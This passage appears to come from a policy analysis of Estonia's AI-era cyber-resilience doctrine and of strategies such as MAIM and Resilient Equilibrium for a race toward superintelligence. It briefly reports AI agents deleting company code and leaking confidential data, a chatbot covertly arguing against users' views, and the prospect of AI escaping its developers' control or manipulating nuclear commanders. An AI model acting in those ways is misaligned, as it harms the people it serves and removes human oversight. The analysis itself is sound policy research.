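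If the prospect of quick recovery influenced Russian choices, saboteurs would tend to avoid targets that can be repaired quickly. The IISS figures offer only weak evidence of this. Energy, where many European countries have planned for disruption for decades, accounted for 7 per cent of incidents in the year to September 2026, compared with 22 per cent for transport and 28 per cent for the arms industry. But the need to interrupt supplies to Ukraine explains that pattern at least as well. Researchers could learn more by recording how quickly each target recovered and whether the attacker struck it again.

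## Applying total defence to AI-enabled attacks: Estonia's 2026 doctrine

Hackers have attacked Estonia repeatedly since 2007, and its recoveries have not deterred them. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026), the Estonian specialists Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues draw on that experience to adapt total defence to attacks that use AI. They accept that no state can keep out every attack and want to make attacks "non-decisive", so that an incident doesn't grow into a national crisis and the attacker spends more than the result is worth.

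The ten authors are four officials, two bankers, a professor of cyber operations, a board member of the Estonian Internet Foundation and two employees of Nortal, a technology company that works for governments. One of the Nortal employees is the lead author, and the company promotes the paper on its website. Nortal could gain business if governments followed the advice to replace old software and strengthen digital identity systems, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. The paper contains no estimate of the cost of following it.

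The paper is a proposal, not law. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which employed two of its authors, offers it as a contribution to debate in Estonia and among its allies. Official policy comes from the government's separate strategy for 2024–2030, *Cyber-conscious Estonia* (2024).

Raieste and colleagues assume that when a hostile state attacks a democracy's computers, it usually wants to make the country look broken to its citizens and the government look slow. Destruction is rarely its only aim. The attacker's prize, B in the decision rule, is then public distrust, so a government can lower r by promptly and honestly explaining what happened, as well as by making quick repairs.

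### Estonia in 2007 and since

In 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Over the next 22 days, cyberattacks made the websites of banks, news media and some government services unavailable. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. According to Forsal.pl's *Estonia odporna na rosyjskie cyberataki*, the attackers stole no data.

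The attackers gained nothing if they wanted the memorial back in the city centre, because it stayed in the cemetery, but three weeks of disruption may have been enough if they only wanted to punish Estonia. Worldcrunch's *How Estonia became the front line for global cyber war defense* points out that the country could have gone back to paper. It went further online instead and adopted its first cybersecurity strategy in 2008.

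The attacks continued, and in one wave in 2024 Russian hacktivists sent nearly three billion malicious requests to public-sector websites in four hours. The Government Office of Estonia's *Cyber threats* says that protective measures have so far prevented any major impact, but that a successful attack with serious national effects is likely within two years. So in Estonia, as in Europe as a whole, there is good evidence that harm has been limited but little sign that attackers have been deterred.

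The total number of incidents is a poor guide to hostile states' behaviour. It rose from 3,314 in 2023 to 6,515 in 2024 and 10,185 in 2025, but most of the 2025 cases were fraud, phishing and malicious redirects, according to *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026), by the state's Information System Authority (RIA). Estonia uses punishment as well as resilience. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, wrote in a column for RBC-Ukraine that the country publicly identifies attackers so that it can impose sanctions, as it did with Russian military intelligence officers.

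### How far AI has changed hacking

According to the white paper, a hacking attempt that took an expert months in 2018 takes hours of computing in 2026, so an attacker can try many targets at once instead of choosing a few. Attackers exploit software flaws within days of their becoming public, and sometimes within hours. The defender has to protect every system and has far less room for error.

AI cannot explain all of this, because by the paper's own figures, the average time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited had already fallen from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, when AI models could still do little hacking on their own. But more recent evidence shows a jump in what they can do.

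In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, distinguishes between the ability to exploit a known flaw and the ability to find one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

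Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the organisations may have found more because they looked harder. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

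Other tests also show that models are capable without proving how dangerous they are. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn notes on the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Early users still had to direct such models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). All these findings date from the first half of 2026, and models have improved since, so it is safer to treat them as a minimum estimate of what current models can do.

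This evidence supports the white paper's call for speed more firmly than its view that defenders fall steadily behind. Defenders can search for flaws with the same models, and Epoch AI observes that many can do so in parallel. It also expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Raieste and colleagues recognise that fast patching is easier for some systems than others. A company can test and replace a web browser quickly, while medical devices, industrial controllers and old government software may stay vulnerable for a long time.

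### The Minimum Viable State

Finland divides its vital functions into 56 tasks. Estonia's 2026 doctrine starts with a much shorter list, the Minimum Viable State, which contains the few functions a country cannot lose even for an hour. It divides all other functions between two lower tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable outage | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population register, digital identity, grid and water control, hospital and emergency-line systems, core payments | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and a rehearsed fallback |
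| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, ports, most healthcare and banking | Hours to days | Legal security duties, audits and published recovery targets |
| Wider economy | Small companies, local-government back offices, consumer services | Best effort, within limits | Basic security rules, enforced through procurement, insurance and consumer law |

A function belongs in the top tier only if its loss would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten life, constitutional government, public order, the state's authority, financial settlement or trust across the country. It must also have no acceptable way to run at a reduced level. Political importance alone is not enough. The doctrine calls for the law to fix the list and limit its length, on the grounds that a state cannot defend anything well if it defends everything equally. The categories could be public while the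 technical details stayed secret.

The paper's own examples show how hard it is to keep the list short. They include property registers, although a country could manage for several days without recording a house sale. The greater danger is that someone alters a register, which a limit on outages does not address. The paper's separate remedy is to give each important entry a digital signature and a link to earlier entries, so that anyone can detect a change.

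Even so, limits in minutes, hours or days are much easier to test than NATO's baseline requirements, which give no maximum time for restoring power. An auditor can switch a system off during an exercise and time how long the replacement takes to start.

The state would also record what each top-tier function depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it if the supply failed. The government could run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share it with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with the right to inspect and leave. The authors apply this reasoning to advanced AI too, since a foreign supplier could withdraw a service, slow it or raise its price when the country most needs it. They consider the systems a country builds around an AI model more strategic than the model itself, but this is true only if the country can obtain another model in time.

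#### Rehearsing the fallback

Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope". A small case from December 2025 shows why. Attackers encrypted two servers at an Estonian family medicine centre, along with its backups. The most recent copy out of their reach dated from 2021, and the centre's work stopped completely, according to RIA's *No Christmas peace in cyberspace in December* (2026).

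Larger hospitals have prepared better. ERR News' *How is Estonia protecting itself against intensifying cyberthreats?* reports that they have held exercises in which all their information systems fail for several days. The head of information security at the North Estonia Medical Centre said staff could still treat patients using pen and paper, though not as many. An attacker would therefore still gain something from longer waiting lists, but much less than from forcing a hospital to close.

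### A shared system of trust

Estonians can file taxes, vote and register a birth online, and each of these services depends on verifying the user's identity. The second policy would bring the systems behind them under one legal standard, as a National Trust Backbone with six parts: digital identity, electronic signatures, official registers, secure data exchange, audit logs and protected hosting. Ministries, banks and other companies would use these systems instead of building weaker ones of their own.

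In 2017 Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people, suspended the certificates on some 750,000 ID cards as a precaution because of a flaw in their chips. The country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove their identity. But the authorities could choose when to suspend the certificates, which they might not be able to do during an attack.

More ordinary failures also show how much depends on these services. According to RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2026), people had problems issuing digital signatures on 1 January. A month later, RIA reported trouble signing in to the tax board's website on the first day for filing income declarations, and a failure that stopped people from using Smart-ID, a widely used digital identity, to open the government's app.

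The white paper admits that a backbone of this kind is the country's "highest-payoff target", because an attacker who breaks it can affect everything that relies on it. In the worked example, if combining services made the target four times as valuable, the defenders would have to cut the attacker's chance of initial success from 0.8 to 0.2 to keep the threshold, r*, at 0.25. The Government Office of Estonia already reports that attackers increasingly target authentication services and other components on which many websites depend.

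The doctrine's solution would be to spend more on the backbone and divide it internally. Estonia would run several forms of digital identity in parallel, each built on different technology, and use the alternatives routinely so that operators know they work. The service that issues identities would be separate from the one that signs documents. No single break-in should disable more than one of the six parts. This is a good design, but it is expensive. Two apparently independent systems may also share a supplier or a telephone network, so the register of dependencies would have to be detailed enough to reveal this.

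#### Running the state from abroad

Estonia also keeps copies of important registers in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. So far this has mainly protected the data from loss, according to 24hod.sk's *Aj keby Rusko obsadilo celú krajinu, digitálny štát má fungovať ďalej* (2026). Officials are now working on a plan to run the state's digital services from abroad if an enemy destroys the data centres at home or occupies the country. Tõnu Grünberg, who helped write both the plan and the white paper, wants every key service to stay available whatever happens, according to N1's *Estonija ima plan za slučaj ruske okupacije*. He has since left the ministry to head the technology infrastructure company Levira.

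An occupier would still hold the territory and so keep most of the gain from an invasion. But the plan could deny the occupier control over the authoritative records of who is a citizen and who owns what, and it would let a government in exile serve anyone who could still reach the internet. The services would run partly on cloud platforms owned by Microsoft and Amazon. That spreads the risk from missiles but increases Estonia's reliance on foreign suppliers, which the white paper identifies as a danger.

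### Authority to act at machine speed

The third policy would make basic security controls mandatory for all regulated organisations, because even a sophisticated attacker will use an easy way in if there is one. It would also replace self-assessment with independent audits for the most important systems. A regulator could "ground" an unsafe system, as an aviation authority grounds aircraft, and force its operator to use the fallback. NATO's resilience commitments include no comparable power.

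The fourth policy concerns speed. Defenders would keep an automatically updated map of the country's digital systems and retire those that have no owner. They would also have legal authority, granted in advance, to act against systems inside the country under defined conditions, and courts would review their decisions afterwards. If an attack takes only hours, a defender who must first get permission may act too late. Finland's Emergency Powers Act also lets the government act first and answer to parliament afterwards, but ministers make the initial decision under that law.

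Under the Estonian proposal, AI systems could contain minor incidents within set rules without waiting for a person. Simpler automation already does much of this work. The North Estonia Medical Centre told ERR News that it sees hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks a month, most of which its systems block. Its analysts investigate 200 to 300 incidents, and about a tenth of those require the hospital to act.

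At that volume, even a very accurate system will make mistakes. If it made 300,000 decisions a month and got one in 100,000 wrong, it would make three errors. Blocking a harmless email does little damage, but Raieste and colleagues warn that a false alarm can isolate a hospital or freeze payments. An attacker might also provoke a false alarm to make the defender cause an outage.

Restricting automatic action to minor incidents reduces this danger, but it leaves the hardest decisions to people. Someone has to decide whether to disconnect a hospital that may be under attack, and a court ruling weeks later cannot undo harm to a patient. The state would need someone with the authority to make that decision on duty at all hours, and the hospital would need a fallback ready before it lost its connection.

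### A national cyber workforce

The fifth policy borrows most openly from total defence. Raieste and colleagues take the Nordic countries, Singapore and Switzerland as models for a single national cyber workforce with six layers:

- citizens who can recognise phishing, fake videos and false official channels
- universities and vocational schools that train specialists and teach security to future engineers, lawyers and administrators
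- full-time professionals, such as incident responders and regulators
- a cyber reserve that trains with the professionals
- shared tools and advice for small companies and voluntary organisations
- rare specialists whom allied countries share

Estonia already has a cyber reserve of experts from state IT agencies and the Cyber Unit of the Defence League, a voluntary defence organisation. But it is short of people to draw on. *Insights from the exploratory research activity* (Sillero Illanes, Ramiro Troitiño and Kasper, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists the supply and retention of talent among the tensions in Estonia's system.

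A reserve does not create new experts, so if a bank's best security engineer is also a reservist, the bank may lose her during a national emergency, when attackers are probably targeting it too. A single cyber workforce would need something like Sweden's register of wartime postings.

The doctrine also calls for the workforce to grow with the threat. The comparison with conscription is weak here, because a small country soon runs out of people to train, while an attacker can make more AI-assisted attempts by buying more computing power. Defenders will need AI to deal with the volume. They will need people most during recovery, to rebuild servers, run hospital wards on paper and decide which service to restore first.

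### Telling the public within a day

A government can make attacks on public trust less effective by quickly explaining what happened. The sixth policy would require public bodies and essential companies to disclose serious incidents within 24 hours. They would write templates for these announcements in advance and rehearse with the regulator and the press. Each ministry would have one well-known official channel where people could check whether a video of a minister was genuine.

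A permanent team would warn the public about common forms of manipulation and answer false claims. The doctrine cites Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency as a working model. It also cites Taiwan, where ministries publish a signed correction about an hour after a rumour appears. To prevent abuse, independent bodies would oversee every defensive tool that affects citizens. Since 2017, Estonians have been able to see who in the state has looked at their personal data.

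Some of this openness is already routine. RIA's *June in cyberspace* (2026) publicly reported 1,232 incidents in one month and disruptions to several important public services. A 24-hour deadline is more demanding, because investigators often don't know the cause of a failure by then. A ministry that blames hackers and then finds a faulty update will have damaged trust. A ministry's first announcement should probably cover only what has stopped working, what people should do and when they will hear more.

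#### What experiments on AI persuasion suggest

Official explanations may have to compete with persuasive AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved their answers 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

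AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. A ministry that corrects such claims one at a time could easily fall behind. But AI's effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later.

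These participants had agreed to a conversation, which a foreign government cannot force on anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that quietly argued against the person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasive success in experiments has carried over to the real world.

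This is reassuring about slow, hidden persuasion by chatbots, but less relevant to a fake video of a minister that appears during a blackout, when people are urgently looking for information. An attacker who releases such a video the day before an election needs it to work for only a day, so an official answer a week later would be useless.

The proposal to warn people in advance has more direct support. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice that AI can be set up to persuade and may present facts selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, these warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48 per cent. In the second experiment, a general warning worked about as well as one that revealed which side the AI would take.

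The content of a warning matters, though. In an experiment with 1,500 British adults, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that labelling the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference. Attitudes moved 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. When participants also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. In both studies people read the warning just before the conversation, so a school lesson or a government leaflet might have a weaker effect.

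Open persuasion can still work when the evidence is good. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs, and telling them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. A government could rebut a rumour openly without necessarily losing its audience. None of these experiments compared announcements made after a day with those made after a week, so the 24-hour limit is still a matter of judgement. But rebuttal does seem possible before all the facts are known. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. In these experiments, a chatbot countered conspiracy theories while investigators still knew very little.

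## Resilience as an alternative to sabotage in the race for advanced AI

A rival with far better AI could still dominate a country that recovers from every cyberattack, as Estonia hopes to. Some strategists think a state could gain such a lead by being the first to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task. If so, its rivals would have a strong reason to act before it succeeds. They could threaten to sabotage its AI projects, or try to become so resilient that it could not dominate them even with that lead.

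### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a country might develop weapons that nobody could counter, or lose control of the system, and either would endanger other states. Those states would therefore try to disable the project first. They might begin by secretly interfering with training runs, in which models learn from data, and go on to attack data centres. A government that expected this would not try to seize a monopoly. Their wider strategy also includes keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands and building up each country's own AI industry.

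Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this combines a prediction that great powers will sabotage each other's projects anyway with a recommendation that governments make this situation more stable, because it is the safest realistic way to reach superintelligence.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear reply. But under MAIM a state strikes before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and argue that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a project that keeps failing is useless to its owner whoever is responsible. In the decision rule, the hostile act is the bid for AI dominance, and MAIM mainly lowers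 p, the bid's chance of success. It is therefore closer to denial than to punishment, although it denies success by attacking the rival's project.

Several critics doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, and so might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Other states could also reserve their most severe threats for the most dangerous method, to push the state towards a safer one.

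They call that method an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. People already use AI in this research but still direct it. Hendrycks and Khoja treat full automation as a suitable red line. They add that red lines need not be exact, and note that no rival has taken down the American power grid although the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But the absence of an attack does not show what prevented it, which is also true of the larger attacks that Russia has not attempted in Europe.

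Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give a probability of about 25 per cent. The inputs are his own judgements, and he notes that the later steps affect the earlier ones, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

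### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. It repeats the main objections to MAIM that Mazarr had already made with two colleagues at RAND. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not believable. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also use it to block the attack.

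Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. He argues that nuclear deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

Mazarr's alternative depends on a different view of how advanced AI will arrive. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps over a fairly long time, and sooner in some fields than in others. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions involve too many interacting causes for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even an important advance may take years to have practical effects, because scientists have to test discoveries and companies have to manufacture products. If so, no country would gain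 complete dominance at a single moment. The more likely danger is a series of separate shocks, such as an extremist group designing a pathogen, criminals attacking infrastructure or an AI system causing harm that nobody intended.

The strategy has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Each would also avoid using new capabilities to subjugate others.
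- **Intelligence and awareness.** Each would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes, detect misuse and loss of control early, and be able to trace attacks to their source.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** Mazarr calls this the centrepiece, as sabotage is for MAIM.

The first element is the hardest to make believable. Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made beforehand could bind it once it had overwhelming power. He mentions that the rules governing American AI systems could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a system without this safeguard, but he suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself so far. The third element can also undermine the first, because investment that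 Americans regard as keeping up may look to China like an attempt to pull far ahead.

#### Protecting the AI industry and protecting society

Mazarr uses "resilience" for two tasks against different threats. One is to protect the country's AI industry from a first strike by hiding, dispersing, defending and strengthening facilities and keeping spares. The attacker is a government that wants to slow its rival down, so the decision rule applies quite directly. If a missile strike is expected to halt American training runs for a year but engineers resume them elsewhere after three months, r is about 0.25. A government that foresaw this would have less reason to attack.

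Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, examines this kind of protection in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do a broad range of important tasks better than people. Mueller warns that a country pays for most of these defences in advance, and that an attacker can target whichever laboratory, power line, chip factory or researcher is left exposed. He adds that denial does little against cheap attacks, the problem behind the fourth of the six conditions.

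Protecting the AI industry also removes the vulnerability MAIM relies on. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that a government favouring MAIM should build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. A government that would rather race should strengthen its data centres and spread training across many sites. It would therefore be hard to combine resilience with MAIM. A country might feel safer with an underground data centre, but its rival might conclude that it was running out of time to act.

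The other task is to protect society from harm caused by AI. Mazarr's list includes secure infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, public training, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services in a reduced form. Finnish and Swedish planners would recognise most of these measures. But Mazarr expects few of the malicious uses to come from other great powers. Repairing water pumps and stockpiling vaccines would limit the harm done by a terrorist or a malfunctioning system, but a terrorist who wants to kill people may not care how quickly the country recovers, and a malfunction cannot be deterred. The main reason to build resilience against these dangers is therefore to prevent harm.

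#### The role of retaliation

Mazarr argues that resilience against other states should guarantee retaliation as well as support recovery. During the Cold War, each superpower kept nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. He wants an equivalent for the AI age, with enough means of retaliation surviving any attack that the attacker could not expect to escape the consequences.

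Resilience here both lowers r and preserves E, the punishment an attacker expects. In his chapter, Mueller groups ways of preventing an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and rewards or reassurance that make peace more attractive. In the decision rule, reassurance raises S, the attacker's payoff from not attacking. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders saw the status quo as desperate, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the AI race for good.

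Resilient Equilibrium combines denial, punishment and reassurance, so nobody could credit resilience alone if it kept the peace. Mazarr offers it as a tentative idea, and no pair of rivals has tried it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes strengthening the American AI industry against attack and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

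### Jackson's case for a resilient latecomer

The race may also matter less than what happens after it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries will compete on the benefits of AI minus the damage it causes. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways that no designer foresaw. AI agents, which take actions on their own, add both complexity and speed. Jackson's early examples include agents that deleted companies' code or leaked confidential information. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five companies said it had a mature system for governing such agents.

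Jackson assumes that AI brings large benefits and considers four levels of damage:

| Scenario | Damage caused by AI | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occasional small incidents, mostly within one company | Large net benefit |
| 2 | Bigger or more frequent incidents, some of which spread | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent major disruption across industries and borders | Small net loss |
| 4 | Near-catastrophic damage that hits countries repeatedly | Large net loss |

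He then compares the country that develops advanced AI first with a runner-up that gets it later but suffers 5 per cent less damage. Suppose AI gives each country benefits worth 100 a year and causes the leader damage worth 90, as might happen in the second scenario. The leader gains 10 a year. The runner-up starts two years later but suffers damage of only 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. Its total gain overtakes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader began. If the leader's damage is 102, as in the third scenario, the leader loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1.

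The result holds only if the damage nearly cancels the benefits. If the leader's damage is only 10, it gains 90 a year and the runner-up gains 90.5, so the runner-up needs about 362 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the first scenario, and he thinks the incidents so far most resemble that one. His comparison also assumes that each country's damage stays constant. If the leader used AI to improve its AI, its benefits might grow every year, and a small reduction in accident damage would not close the gap.

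The latecomer can also learn from the leader's mistakes and may not have to repay the vast sums the leader invested, but it must be able to get the technology. Jackson's argument does not refute MAIM, because he deliberately sets aside the futures MAIM is meant to prevent, in which the first country gains a huge and lasting advantage.

Jackson does offer a partial answer to a rival that simply grows faster. Resilience can help a country keep more of its own growth, though it cannot stop the rival's. His recommendations borrow from Cold War civil defence and from American preparations for terrorism after 2001. Companies would limit how fast an AI agent can act and which systems it can reach. Power and water operators would keep ways to run without AI. Local emergency managers would work out in advance which system to shut down if an agent disrupts the grid, and whether they have the legal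 authority to do so. Jackson notes that most of these measures work without anyone establishing who or what caused the disruption.

That is a good reason to adopt them, but it has little to do with deterrence. Although his scenarios include criminals and hostile use of AI, his main argument concerns accidents and disruption, in which no foreign government decides whether to attack. The argument supports resilience as a way to limit damage and compete, but does not show whether resilience would deter a hostile state.

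### Would a decisive lead come suddenly?

MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium differ most over how quickly an AI lead could grow and whether it would produce weapons that disarm a rival. A resilient society would have no time to adapt if its rival gained a large lead and such weapons within weeks, and it might have nothing left to retaliate with. But if the rivals stayed nearly level for years, threats of sabotage would risk war to prevent a decisive lead that was not imminent.

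Hendrycks and Khoja expect the sudden lead to come from automated research. Their critics argue that American and Chinese AI systems are probably only months apart, so neither country can get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous if the country in front automated its research first and did a decade's work in a year. They also note that most of the leading AI companies are planning for this, so a government cannot safely assume it won't happen.

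Generous, Cook and Pruet, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, share part of this concern. Their 2025 paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warns that AI is progressing so fast that a lead of several months could give one side a massive strategic advantage. Strategic defences change much more slowly. The United States began building its first *Columbia*-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade.

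They also give evidence against Mazarr's view that progress in biology will come only slowly. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. However, predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined problem, and a weapon must also work in the physical world.

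The 2026 evidence on hacking partly supports both sides. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which is roughly the size of jump that worries Generous and colleagues. But the jump was clear for exploiting known flaws and much less clear for finding new ones, as Mazarr's prediction of uneven progress would suggest. It also gave no country a monopoly on power. Still, one model's hacking ability is weak evidence of how quickly AI could improve itself once people no longer direct the research. A steady trend up to that point would not rule out a sudden change afterwards.

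#### Can AI disarm a nuclear power?

Better AI would also have to produce a usable military advantage. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make the attack harder with decoys, random movements and control systems disconnected from outside networks.

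Even a perfect missile shield would not make the attacker safe, because a desperate state could smuggle nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Economic growth would not help the attacker much either. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon adds that an army cannot use a brilliant new weapon design without factories, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions.

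This is the best support for Mazarr's strategy, because retaliation could remain possible even if AI research sped up suddenly. Generous and colleagues, despite their concern about sudden change, also think the United States could probably keep some means of inflicting unacceptable damage in retaliation by preparing many kinds of weapon, though they acknowledge that this could set off an arms race. Fearon's argument covers only states with well-protected nuclear forces, and he says he doesn't know what could be done against an AI that could manipulate the people who command them. His argument also doesn't address the possibility that a country loses control of its own AI, which Hendrycks and Khoja regard as a danger to everyone.

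#### The speeds at which each strategy works

Very rapid AI progress would also be a problem for MAIM. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney argues that China may not notice very fast progress in time, while slow progress may never give the United States a decisive lead. Sabotage is therefore most useful at speeds between these extremes.

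| How a decisive lead might develop | Threats of sabotage | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| In days or weeks | Rivals may notice too late | Too late if new weapons can disarm a rival |
| Over months or a few years | Rivals could act in time, but would risk war | Existing preparations help, and retaliation may survive, but there is little time to build more |
| Never, because rivals stay close behind | Risk war for little gain | Has time to develop and limits damage from repeated shocks |

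For the middle case, Hendrycks and Khoja have a serious answer to the charge that MAIM is dangerous. They say the danger comes from the race itself. Frightened states would spy on and attack each other's projects with or without a doctrine, so agreed steps of escalation, inspections and regular talks would be better than letting each government improvise. A threat of sabotage could also make an agreement enforceable, because states rarely accept limits they cannot check.

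Those who share Mazarr's view can answer that a doctrine changes what governments prepare to do. If the United States and China plan strikes, train for them and announce what would trigger them, a false report becomes more dangerous. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions, from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to nuclear explosions high above the United States. A state might stop at an early step, but it could not be sure its rival would stop there too.

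But slow progress would not guarantee calm. Sarah Kreps argues in a volume with colleagues that the greatest danger may be a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so faster and more open development could be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Mazarr's gradual path would need very good intelligence to avoid the uncertainty Kreps describes, which is one reason his second element matters.

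Leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI progress could matter as much as the pace itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who believed that whoever got AGI first would have a decisive advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A real government with that belief might attack a rival that was making only gradual progress. Mazarr thinks leaders will see that progress is gradual. He also thinks neither Washington nor Beijing has so far acted as if a decisive moment were near. If he is wrong about either government, protecting AI facilities and nuclear forces would matter more than his promise of restraint.

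## What carries over from total defence to a rival's AI advantage

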